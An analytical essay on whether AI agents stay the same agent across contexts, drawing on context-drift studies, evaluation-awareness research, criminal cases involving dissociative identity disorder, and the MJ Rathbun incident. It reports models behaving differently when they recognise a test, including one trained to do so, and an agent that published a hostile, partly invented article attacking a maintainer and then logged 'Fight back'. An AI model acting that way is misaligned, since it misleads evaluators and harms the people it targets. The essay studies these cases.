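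In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find drift in coding work. They used 57 real sessions donated by programmers, some of them hours long. They copied, or forked, a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the question could not affect the original. For comparison, they asked the model the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the manner of an assistant. As an example of drift, a model that normally denies having preferences might, after a long session, name Python as its favourite language and explain why.

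On one 9,643-step session, 17 of 23 models differed from the comparison by at least 0.30 points. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1. Across all sessions, the shift was present a tenth of the way through and did not grow after that. Replacing the early part of a session with a summary made almost no difference on average across 169 replacements. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect to the session's real history, which suggests that the models were responding to a kind of context rather than to that session's particular content.

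The size of the effect is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even on whether the average across all the sessions was positive or negative. Most of the change was in tone and in willingness to express preferences. Answers hardly changed when the model was asked directly what it was. A change in a buying agent's tone does not make it less honest about what it buys. Still, four Claude models became worse at following a simple instruction to output one command and nothing else. Lu and colleagues may have missed this kind of drift because their coding conversations were short and stayed on the subject.

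### Behaviour under test

A test is itself a setting, and models can often recognise it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. The paper distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in written reasoning, and acting on that recognition.

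The earlier work surveyed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when reasoning models with public weights mentioned the test, this had little causal effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions raised the rate at which Kimi K2.5 refused requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, so part of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models noticing the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem altered test awareness inside models, the size and even the direction of the effect on safety varied between models.

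*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in their reasoning in under 5 per cent of cases in every condition. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

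Researchers have also deliberately trained a model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations and leave them out in ordinary use. The model follows a consistent rule, but someone who saw only its test results would always be wrong about what it does in ordinary use. The same would be true of an agent that refused improper payments only when it suspected an audit.

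### One agent, several characters or none

There are at least three ways to read these results. The first is that one agent has dispositions that depend on the situation, as a person may be reserved at work and loud at a football match.

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in the 1990s that much of human personality has this form. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) summarises their theory as describing a person by *if-then* signatures, which are stable patterns in how that person responds to different features of a situation. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright had observed children at a summer camp, where one child might regularly become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, while another might show the opposite pattern. Two such children could have the same average level of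 aggression, but that average would poorly predict how either would behave in a particular situation.

Philosophers disagree about how much character people have if their behaviour changes with the situation. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris drew on an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. Doris concluded that few people have broad traits, such as compassion, that show in all sorts of situations, though they may have narrow traits that are stable in one kind of situation. Critics including Rachana Kamtekar and Gopal Sreenivasan replied that participants may see a situation differently from the experimenters. A student who hurries past may be trying not to let down the people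 waiting for him, and so may be acting consistently with how he sees the situation. The experimenters also observed each student only once, whereas testers can put an AI agent through the same scene a hundred times, which makes its narrow traits much easier to establish.

Neither side in this dispute thinks the student who hurried past was a different person from the one who would have stopped on a quieter day, which is good support for the first reading, at least as a default. The findings that a model's position depends on the latest message, and that unrelated coding sessions have similar effects, also fit this reading. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) adds further support. It found that a model with one fixed personality description gave different impressions depending on its assigned role. The paper compares this with people showing different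 sides of themselves in different roles, but does not conclude that models have personalities.

On the second reading, one model runs several characters. Anthropic's summary of the Assistant Axis work describes the user as talking to a character, and raises the possibility that odd behaviour means the Assistant has "wandered off stage" and another character has taken over. Some results fit this reading. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and pushed its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

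*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) showed that the same model, GPT-4o, favoured whichever character its instructions named. The researchers asked it to attach one of two model names to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On ChatGPT's public website, its choices favoured GPT over Google's Gemini 98 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 53 per cent, about what chance would give, when the researchers used the application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software. There the model had no instructions stating what it was. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT restored the preference. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

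The second reading makes it hard to count the characters. Alex Carter has a name and a career, but in most of the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the model moved gradually along the axis, and no particular turn marks the change from one character to another. The Assistant itself may not be sharply defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports the writer Nostalgebraist's view that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training.

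On the third reading, there is no stable agent. Its supporters could cite the identifiability scores of 0, or the conclusion of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that what language models say about themselves is generic. But both mainly concern self-description, and an agent can describe itself badly while behaving quite regularly. Better evidence would be behaviour that varied unpredictably when measured repeatedly in the same setting.

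### A stable profile and a change

Suppose testers ask Tally to pay for flour by sending money to a manager's private bank account, which is improper. Under formal instructions that set out the payment rules, Tally refuses in 97 of 100 runs. In a hurried chat with someone who claims a delivery is waiting, it refuses in 55 of 100. A month later, the testers repeat both tests and get the same results.

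This is a stable if-then profile. Tally nearly always refuses when the instructions are formal, but only slightly more often than not when the chat is hurried. The bakery chain may not like the profile but can plan around it, for instance by not letting Tally make payments from a chat. Tally's average of 76 doesn't show this pattern, and it would be the same if the two settings swapped results.

Suppose instead that Tally's refusals under formal instructions fall from 97 in the first month to 55 in the second. The gap is again 42 points, but this time the testers have held the setting fixed. The March result no longer predicts what Tally will do, so something else must have changed, perhaps the weights, a line of the instructions, the notes in memory, or something in the test that nobody thought to control.

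A 42-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs are independent, it is about eight times the standard error, the usual measure of how much such a difference varies by luck. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If an unchanged agent refuses 55 per cent of the time, two batches of 100 runs could easily differ by seven points. An exact repeat of 55 is therefore partly luck and would not rule out a real shift of ten points. Kaplan recommends a *null test*, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much the results vary. On his questions about self-interest, they typically differed by about 3 points.

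Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found real examples of both patterns, a difference between settings and a change over time. They used another model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and scored ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. In tests from the same period, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ordinary chat window. GPT-5, tested through the same API connection and under the same model name, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but by October the balance had reversed by a similar margin. GPT-4o's API results were much the same on both dates, which makes a change in the testing method a less likely explanation. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts,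 but the reversal is too large to dismiss. Kaplan points out that a provider can direct an API model name to an updated model without telling anyone.

A change can also be invisible in one setting and large in another. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, then asked them whether they would take opportunities to expand their own resources or influence. A copy trained on advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful gave the approved answer only about 1 point less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights trailed by 30 points. Similarly, if Tally's figure under formal instructions were 97 again, that would not guarantee that its figure in hurried chats was still 55. The testers have to repeat the whole profile, and a certificate that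 mentions only the figure of 97 would mislead the mill.

Even a complete, perfectly stable profile would not establish that September's Tally is numerically the same agent as March's. If the chain forks Tally, each copy should have both refusal rates, about 97 and 55 per cent, but the copies are two agents with one profile, like Parfit's white billiard balls. The fall from 97 to 55 doesn't establish that September's Tally is a new agent either. An employee may have deleted a sentence from Tally's instructions, or the chain may have shut Tally down and given its name and email address to a different system, and the refusal rates could be identical in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the mill would need a record of what the chain replaced and a view about which replacements leave an agent the same agent.

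Repeating the tests also cannot distinguish the first two readings, because one agent with two dispositions would produce the same refusals as two characters with one disposition each. The choice could still matter after a loss. If the formal Tally and the hurried Tally are different characters, the chain might argue that the one that sent the money had never promised to refuse, as some defendants with dissociative identity disorder have argued in criminal court that another personality committed the crime.

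## How criminal courts treat defendants with dissociative identity disorder

In September 1980 an Ohio woman, Robin Grimsley, faced a charge of drunk driving. Her blood alcohol level was 0.21 per cent, about twice the level at which Ohio presumed a driver to be under the influence. She argued that another personality, Jennifer, had been controlling her body. Defendants like Grimsley are the closest human precedent for an agent that has one name but remembers and behaves differently in different settings.

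### The diagnosis and the two defences

Grimsley's diagnosis was multiple personality disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association renamed dissociative identity disorder in 1994. *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, 2001) summarises the association's criteria. A patient has two or more distinct identities or personality states, at least two of which repeatedly take control of behaviour. The patient also forgets more important personal information than ordinary forgetfulness can explain, and the symptoms are not directly caused by alcohol, drugs or a medical condition. Courts and psychiatrists call the usually dominant personality the *host* and the others *alters*.

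Some mental health experts doubt that dissociative identity disorder exists. Others suspect that therapists produce the alters by suggestion, as *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) reports in its argument about AI agents. Courts have often accepted the diagnosis and moved directly to its legal consequences. In Grimsley's case, the prosecution appears to have conceded the diagnosis.

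The psychiatrist Beahrs writes that an offender deserves punishment only if he knows what he is doing and why, and is able to choose otherwise. American law has a defence for when either condition is missing. Behnke's *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder* (1997) explains that insanity usually means not knowing the nature or the wrongfulness of one's act, although some states also excuse people who could not control themselves. The involuntariness defence covers acts such as those done while sleepwalking or under hypnosis. Neither defence fits a defendant who was awake and sane at every moment but whose personalities don't share their memories.

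### The personality in control

Robin Grimsley told the court that news of a lump in her breast had caused her to switch to another personality, Jennifer, who was impulsive and angry and had a drinking problem. She said that as Robin she had no control over Jennifer and almost no memory of the drive. Drunk driving was a strict-liability offence, so the prosecution did not have to prove intent. Her two remaining defences were that she had acted involuntarily and that she had been insane.

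In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), Judge Black rejected both arguments. Black assumed that the break between Robin and Jennifer was complete, but held that "there was only one person driving the car". It did not matter which personality was in control, as long as that personality was conscious and acting of her own volition, and nobody had shown that Jennifer was not. Black also reasoned that excusing Grimsley because of her missing memories would excuse every defendant whose memory was blocked. The court reversed her conviction only because the trial judge had wrongly refused her a jury.

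A Georgia court followed this reasoning a year later. In the summer of 1981, Phyllis Sharon Kirkland robbed two banks, wearing a wig and sunglasses and carrying a pistol. After the second robbery, the police stopped her car and found the money inside. Within hours she confessed and showed the sheriff where she had thrown her disguise. Her defence attributed the robberies to a personality called "Bad Sharon".

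In *Kirkland v. State* (1983), Judge Birdsong refused to "parcel criminal accountability out among the various inhabitants of the mind". If the defendant could tell right from wrong when she robbed the bank, and no delusion had overpowered her will, it did not matter to the court whether she had other personalities, or even moods, in which she would not have robbed it. Birdsong upheld a verdict of guilty but mentally ill, which convicts the defendant but provides for treatment.

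The same court confirmed the rule in *Kirby v. State* (1991). William Kirby, a used-car dealer, had defrauded customers and investors of nearly $300,000. His psychiatrist described a "good" personality named Bill, who felt guilty about the frauds, and a "bad" one named Kirby, who knew they were wrong "but probably didn't care". The defense argued that developments in psychiatry had made the Kirkland decision outdated. Chief Judge Sognier answered that wider recognition of the disorder was no reason to excuse people who had it.

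### The host and the other personalities

A federal appeals court took a different approach with Bridget Denny-Shaffer, a labour and delivery nurse. In May 1991 she introduced herself at a hospital in Las Cruces, New Mexico, as a medical student named Linda and left with a newborn boy. She drove to a former boyfriend's home in Texas and presented the baby as his, with blood on the sheets and a placenta in a bag as evidence of the birth. The police and the FBI stopped her car thirteen days after the kidnapping.

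According to Judge Holloway's opinion in *U.S. v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), experts for both sides thought an alter named Rina, perhaps with another named Bridget, had been in control when Denny-Shaffer took a baby. They disagreed about whether the host, Gidget, had consciously taken any part. Federal law required the defendant to prove her insanity, and her own expert did not know whether Rina and Bridget had understood that taking the baby was wrong. The trial judge therefore ruled that there was no insanity defence for a jury to consider, found Denny-Shaffer guilty and sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

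Holloway's court reversed the conviction. In the passages that Behnke quotes, the court called it "unreasonable" to consider only the alters who knew of the offence and ignore proof that the host did not. It held that "defendant" in the insanity statute could mean the host or dominant personality. The court did not acquit Denny-Shaffer, but it allowed her to argue that she was insane because Gidget, the host, could not appreciate what Rina was doing. The gap in the evidence about Rina, which had defeated the defence at trial, no longer decided the case.

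Behnke identifies a third test in a Hawaii case, *State v. Rodrigues* (1984), which required a separate assessment of each personality's criminal responsibility. The court did not say what should happen if some were guilty and others innocent. Some courts can avoid that question. In *State v. Dumas* (2012), the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld a woman's convictions for assault and drunk driving. She had at least seven personalities, and an alter may have been in control, but the trial court had found that she and her alters all knew that drinking and driving was dangerous. Insanity defences based on multiple personalities rarely succeed, according to MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder*.

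### The innocent personality

Two of Denny-Shaffer's alters, Bird and Paul, apparently neither knew about the kidnapping nor took part in it. A prison sentence would have confined them along with Rina, because they shared one body. The legal scholar Elyn Saks considers this unjust. In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), written with Stephen Behnke, she appeals to the principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to imprison one innocent person. She would excuse the defendant unless every alter took part in the crime or could have prevented it.

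Saks gives three arguments for this rule. Alters may be separate persons, since some meet the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conditions for being a person, which include rationality, language and self-consciousness. They may instead be centres of consciousness similar enough to persons to deserve the same protection. Or they may be fragments of one deeply divided person, in which case a crime by one fragment does not represent the whole person, much as a sleepwalker's act does not. She also finds the courts' tests inconsistent, because a court that treats Jennifer as enough of a person to be guilty must also treat Robin as enough of one to be innocent. The host has no special claim, because a different alter may later take over that role.

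Behnke worked on the book but argued the opposite in his own article the same year. He thinks that an alter is a mental state of a person and that only a person can act, form an intention or commit a crime. On this view, jailing the defendant does not jail an innocent party. The court should ask whether Denny-Shaffer was insane or acting involuntarily in the state she calls Rina. Her planning and her attempts to avoid the police suggest that she was neither. Treating the defendant as one person will therefore usually lead to the same verdict as judging the personality in control, but Behnke does not have to explain why one alter's guilt should count for more than another's innocence. He also warns that treating alters as people may worsen the split that doctors are trying to heal.

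Under Behnke's view, a person may go to prison for a crime they don't remember at all. Grimsley also argued that jail would devastate her progress after more than three years of psychotherapy. Courts can take these hardships into account in sentencing, or through a verdict like Georgia's, without finding that somebody else committed the offence.

### Arguments for one person

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke answer Saks's first argument with an ordinary man called Norm. Norm on a particular day, or in a particular mood, is rational, uses language and has rights, but only because Norm has these properties. Alters could meet Dennett's conditions in the same way, as parts of one person's life. The conditions are meant to distinguish persons from plants and animals, not to count persons. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens both satisfy them, but they were one man. By the same reasoning, the model that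 introduced itself as Alex Carter in the experiments on shifting behaviour did not become a second agent by doing so.

Their own argument relies on a sufficient condition for identity. Two personalities are the same person if they share a whole body and brain, their chains of memories converge on some of the same experiences, and nobody else has exactly similar memories. Personalities that fail this condition may still be the same person. Memories converge when, for example, two alters both remember a first day at day care, before the disorder began. Only one child was there, so both memories belong to the person that child became. Robin and Jennifer probably have such memories, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke admit that this would be hard to prove.

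Criminal courts do not require a defendant's character to have stayed the same since the crime. A heroin addict whose religious conversion changes almost everything about him can still inherit under his grandfather's will and is still liable for his earlier crimes. If a change of personality ended liability, criminals could plan to escape punishment by changing theirs.

Matthews (2003), in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, agrees that such patients are single persons but rejects this proof. Everyone already accepts that Robin and Jennifer share a brain, and that is what makes the case puzzling, so he thinks the shared brain cannot also be the solution. As a counterexample to the memory condition, he imagines surgeons dividing the brain of a young boy called Gaz and putting the halves into two bodies. Both survivors remember Gaz's first day at school, yet they are plainly two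 people. The example shows that converging memories are not enough by themselves, though it does not refute the combined condition, since the survivors no longer share a whole brain. Matthews adds that a few shared memories are too few to establish identity, citing Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness.

### Loss of control as an excuse

Matthews points out that a defendant must be the person who committed the crime to be guilty of it, but that proving she is does not settle whether she was responsible. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would normally excuse her only if she was insane at the time, for example because of a delusion. Kennett and Matthews object in *Identity, control and responsibility* (2002) that this is too narrow. According to Matthews's summary, they argue that the disorder itself severely undermines self-control, so the patient may not be responsible for the act even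 though she did it. But once she knows that her condition could be harmful, she has a responsibility to address it.

That argument can excuse Grimsley without making Jennifer a separate person. It also raises the question of what Grimsley, who had been in therapy since 1977, could have done to keep Jennifer from driving. Maiese (2017), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility*, regards the patient as one person with delusions of disownership, who does not recognise some of her own impulses as hers. The patient still has the capacity for autonomy, but her ability to exercise it is damaged, so Maiese considers her weakly responsible for what she does, a position between excuse and full responsibility.

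### An agent that leaks under one set of instructions

Suppose the bakery chain runs Tally under two sets of instructions. The first, for purchasing, tells Tally to keep suppliers' prices confidential, which it nearly always does in tests. An employee writes the second for a trade fair where Tally answers millers' questions. This set tells Tally to be open and helpful. At the fair, Tally sends one mill's price list to a competitor. Tally uses the same weights, notes and email account under both sets.

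A court that judged the personality in control would examine only the trade-fair thread. The closest equivalent to asking whether Jennifer was conscious would be asking whether the thread's context included the warning that the list was confidential. For volition, the court would ask whether the model chose to send the list or a software fault attached the wrong file. These questions are rough substitutes, but an investigator with complete logs could answer them. If the model had the warning and sent the list anyway, Tally's good record under the purchasing instructions would be no defence.

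The host test works badly here. If the purchasing configuration is the host because Tally spends most of its time in it, the leak is excusable, since that configuration had no information about it. An operator could then keep a well-behaved default and give all the risky work to other configurations. Someone could also argue that the host is the model's default character without any instructions, which has never done any of the purchasing.

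Examining each configuration separately, as in the Rodrigues case, would help the chain learn when Tally leaks, but the mill still would not know whom to hold responsible. Saks's rule would excuse Tally because the purchasing configuration took no part in the leak. The rule could excuse almost any agent, since somebody can usually write instructions under which the same model would have refused.

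Treating Tally as one agent throughout gives the mill the simplest answer. Tally leaked the list, and nobody needs to decide how many characters it has. The mill would still have to seek compensation from the chain, and here Kennett and Matthews's argument about control is more useful than any of the courts' tests. Robin could not prevent the switch to Jennifer, but an employee of the chain deliberately switched Tally to the trade-fair instructions. If earlier tests had revealed the leak, the chain also knew of the problem and could have kept price lists out of those threads.

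### The limits of the comparison

Tally resembles these defendants in three ways. Its memory is partial, since a purchasing thread may contain no record of what happened at the fair. Its configurations share resources, so closing the email account would stop both of them, just as prison would confine both Robin and Jennifer. Outsiders also deal with it under one name, so the mill that lost its price list is in much the same position as the bank employees, who saw one robber.

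The strongest argument for treating the human defendant as one person does not apply to Tally, however. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke rely on the defendant having a single body and brain, and Tally has neither. Its threads move between machines, and other people's agents use the same weights. Hu and colleagues, who use the disorder to argue against reputation scores for AI agents, say that Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke also require continuity of character, a condition the pair actually reject.

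Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's argument also requires that nobody else have exactly similar memories. That is a safe assumption about human beings but not about Tally, because the chain could give a second agent all of Tally's notes in minutes. The same thing happened to Gaz, but only in a thought experiment.

Instructions are also much easier to change than a personality. Grimsley's therapy had lasted years, whereas the chain can delete the trade-fair instructions in a minute and restore them just as quickly. If the chain keeps records, rival experts need not argue about whether the two configurations exist. But a promise that the leaking Tally is gone gives little assurance unless someone can check that nobody has restored it.

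The problem of the innocent personality arises only if punishment is bad for whoever undergoes it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that people can fear a future punishment even if they expect to have a different personality by then. Nobody has established that an AI agent can fear punishment or suffer from it. Suspending Tally for a month would also stop the purchasing configuration, which leaked nothing, but the bakery chain is the only party known to be worse off as a result.

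## The MJ Rathbun agent, whose models and instructions could change under one name

The Ohio courts could judge Robin Grimsley's case without settling who Jennifer was, because everyone knew whose body had been driving the car. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun wrote a hostile article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, who at first knew only the agent's name and some of its online accounts. The agent's operator later wrote that several models had run under that name. The agent could also rewrite its own instructions.

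### The rejected code and the article

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the incident, Shambaugh (2026) explains that AI coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers therefore required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the changes.

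The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a change to matplotlib. The change replaced one function with a faster one in three places, and the agent measured a 36 per cent fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The task was labelled "good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than the change itself would have taken him, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the agent's request, saying the task was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

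On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's record and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from him, which it presented as hypocrisy. It blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice. According to Shambaugh, it also stated invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent then commented on the closed request with a link to the article and the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

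A second post on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and draws lessons from them, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

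### The search for the operator

Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and tell him which model it used and what its instructions were. To prove ownership, a claimant had to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the claimant controlled the account, but not who had written the article.

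A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have instructed it, since one message could have been enough.

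The agent's own comments did not help identify the operator. In one, it wrote that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it and, after the incident, had told it not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers, but both names are the agent's own. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it.

Six days after the article appeared, the operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. It called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

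The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went online, and said they had replied to news of the criticism with "you should act more professional". One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" seems to be missing, since the lines on either side are denials. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the GitHub account then went inactive.

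### The public record and the operator's word

Anyone could check the code request, the article, the comments, the apology and the hours of activity. Only the operator's word supports the claims that the agent rotated among models and that nobody ordered or approved the article. The evidence for the instruction file is only slightly better. The agent had posted a copy that matched the operator's except for several missing lines at the end, but the operator could have written both.

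Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. As evidence for the first, he cited the speed of the research and writing, the difference between the agent's prose and the operator's misspelt statement, and the absence of further attacks. But the operator was anonymous, had a reason to play down any involvement and could have sent instructions throughout the 59 hours. Willison thought an agent of this kind might well have done it unprompted, but that an owner could easily prompt one to do it. The odds are one well-informed person's judgement. Full logs from the virtual machine could settle most of the question, but Shambaugh had only the activity on GitHub.

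The operator bears considerable responsibility even on the version of events most favourable to them. They gave the agent the means to publish, told it to respond without asking, and left it running after learning of the complaints. Kennett and Matthews's point about patients who know their condition could be harmful applies more easily here, since the operator could have switched the agent off at any time.

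### A personality kept in files

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools on the user's own computer. A text file named SOUL.md describes an OpenClaw agent's personality, and other files hold its memory. The software puts the text of these files into the context each time it calls the model, much as Tally's controlling software supplies its instructions and notes. In its reply, the model can also request a change to one of these files, including SOUL.md, and later calls then include the changed text.

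OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md invites such changes with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to update the file as the agent learns who it is. Both the standard file and Rathbun's state that the agent wakes up fresh in each session and persists through its files. Both also require the agent to tell the user about any change to SOUL.md.

Where the standard file continues "You're becoming someone", Rathbun's described the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when right, to champion free speech, and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

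He suspects that a human wrote the misspelt lines and that the agent may have added some of the others. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. Without a dated history of the file, nobody can tell whether the agent became combative through a person's edits or its own.

An operator who stores an agent's personality as text can change the model and roughly keep the character. The new model receives the same description and notes, but it may interpret "Don't stand down" more or less aggressively than the old one did. The operator rotated models, and nobody has said which one wrote the article on 11 February.

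### The Ship of Theseus

Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Arguably it was, because each repair was small and left the ship whole. Thomas Hobbes later made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone kept the old planks and reassembled them in their original order. There would then be two ships, one with an unbroken history and the other with the original parts.

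Each new plank in the ship did the same job as the old one, so the ship kept its shape, whereas changing the Rathbun agent's model replaces everything that interprets its instructions at once, and the new model may interpret them differently. An equivalent of Hobbes's second ship is also easy to build, because the operator published SOUL.md and anyone could load it into OpenClaw with one of the models the operator had used. This copy might behave more like the agent of 11 February than the operator's own agent did a week later, but it would not have written the article and could not log in to take it down.

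Whether Rathbun remained the same agent therefore depends on which parts count.

- *The name and accounts* stayed the same, and outsiders could see that they did. But the operator's statement appeared on the same blog as the agent's posts, so a shared account doesn't show that one author wrote everything on it.
- *The files* passed from session to session, although their contents could change.
- *The goal* of contributing to scientific software lasted before and after the article. Other people can give their own agents the same goal.
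- *The operator* was apparently the same person throughout, according to the operator.

If an agent is a running installation whose parts people can replace, one agent wrote both the attack article and the apology. If an agent is instead a model, different agents may have written them. The first definition is more useful to someone who has been attacked, because it attributes the article to something that can still remove it, but it doesn't guarantee how the installation will behave next.

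### Layered mutability

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, ranks the parts of an agent by how they change. The framework has five layers. The first two are the model's original training and the later training that shapes its manner and its refusals. The third is self-narrative, which includes files like SOUL.md. The fourth is memory, and the fifth is any change that the agent brings about in its own weights while in use. Each layer gets a score between 0 and 1 for its rate of change, its visibility to people overseeing the agent, its reversibility, and its effect on later behaviour. Tallam combines the scores into a "governance load", a rough measure of how hard the layer is to oversee:

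load = rate × effect × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect | Reversibility | Visibility | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

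The load for memory is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.61. Tallam offers the numbers as illustrations and did not measure them. The self-narrative changes fastest but has the lowest load, because an overseer can read the file, compare versions and restore an old one.

Two of the scores would be very different for Rathbun. Tallam treats the original training as nearly fixed because the agent cannot alter it, but the operator could replace the whole model. Raising that layer's rate of change to 0.70, the same as memory's, would increase its load from 0.07 to about 2.3. If the operator could easily switch back, with a reversibility of 0.95, the load would be only about 0.12. Switching back is much easier for an operator who has a record of which model ran when and can still access that model.

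The other score, visibility, depends on who is looking. The operator could open SOUL.md at any time, but Shambaugh could not see it until someone published it. For him, visibility was close to 0 before then, which raises the load of the self-narrative from 0.02 to nearly 0.5. The layer that is easiest for an operator to oversee may be completely hidden from the people the agent deals with.

Tallam also tested whether restoring the self-description restores the behaviour. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini began with instructions in its self-description to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be decisive, then had the agent store memories of users who wanted fast, confident answers. Another model scored how strongly the agent's advice on five problems, such as a suspicious payment, showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the careful description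 and no memories, and 7.0 with the decisive description and the memories. When Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68 per cent of the shift remained.

The experiment is small, and Tallam did not test an agent that had met the same users under the careful description from the start. Some of the remaining decisiveness may therefore come from following the users' stored requests rather than from the earlier description. Still, someone who tried to fix Rathbun by deleting "Don't stand down" from SOUL.md would face the same difficulty if its memory held the lessons of its second post, because the next session could open with both a milder description and a note to "fight back".

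### Six small changes

Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose an agent goes through six updates, each of which preserves 80 per cent of its memories and dispositions. If each update removes a fifth of whatever is left from the original, only about 26 per cent of the original remains after the sixth (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

Smaller changes lead to the same result more slowly. An agent that edited its files once a day and kept 95 per cent of their contents each time would have about 26 per cent of the original left after 26 days.

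The losses need not compound this way. If every update replaced the same 20 per cent, such as a list of current tasks, the other 80 per cent would survive indefinitely. If each update removed a different 20 per cent of the original, nothing would be left after five updates. The 26 per cent figure is the expected result if each update is as likely to replace old material as new. Nobody has published the number of updates to Rathbun or measured how much each one preserved.

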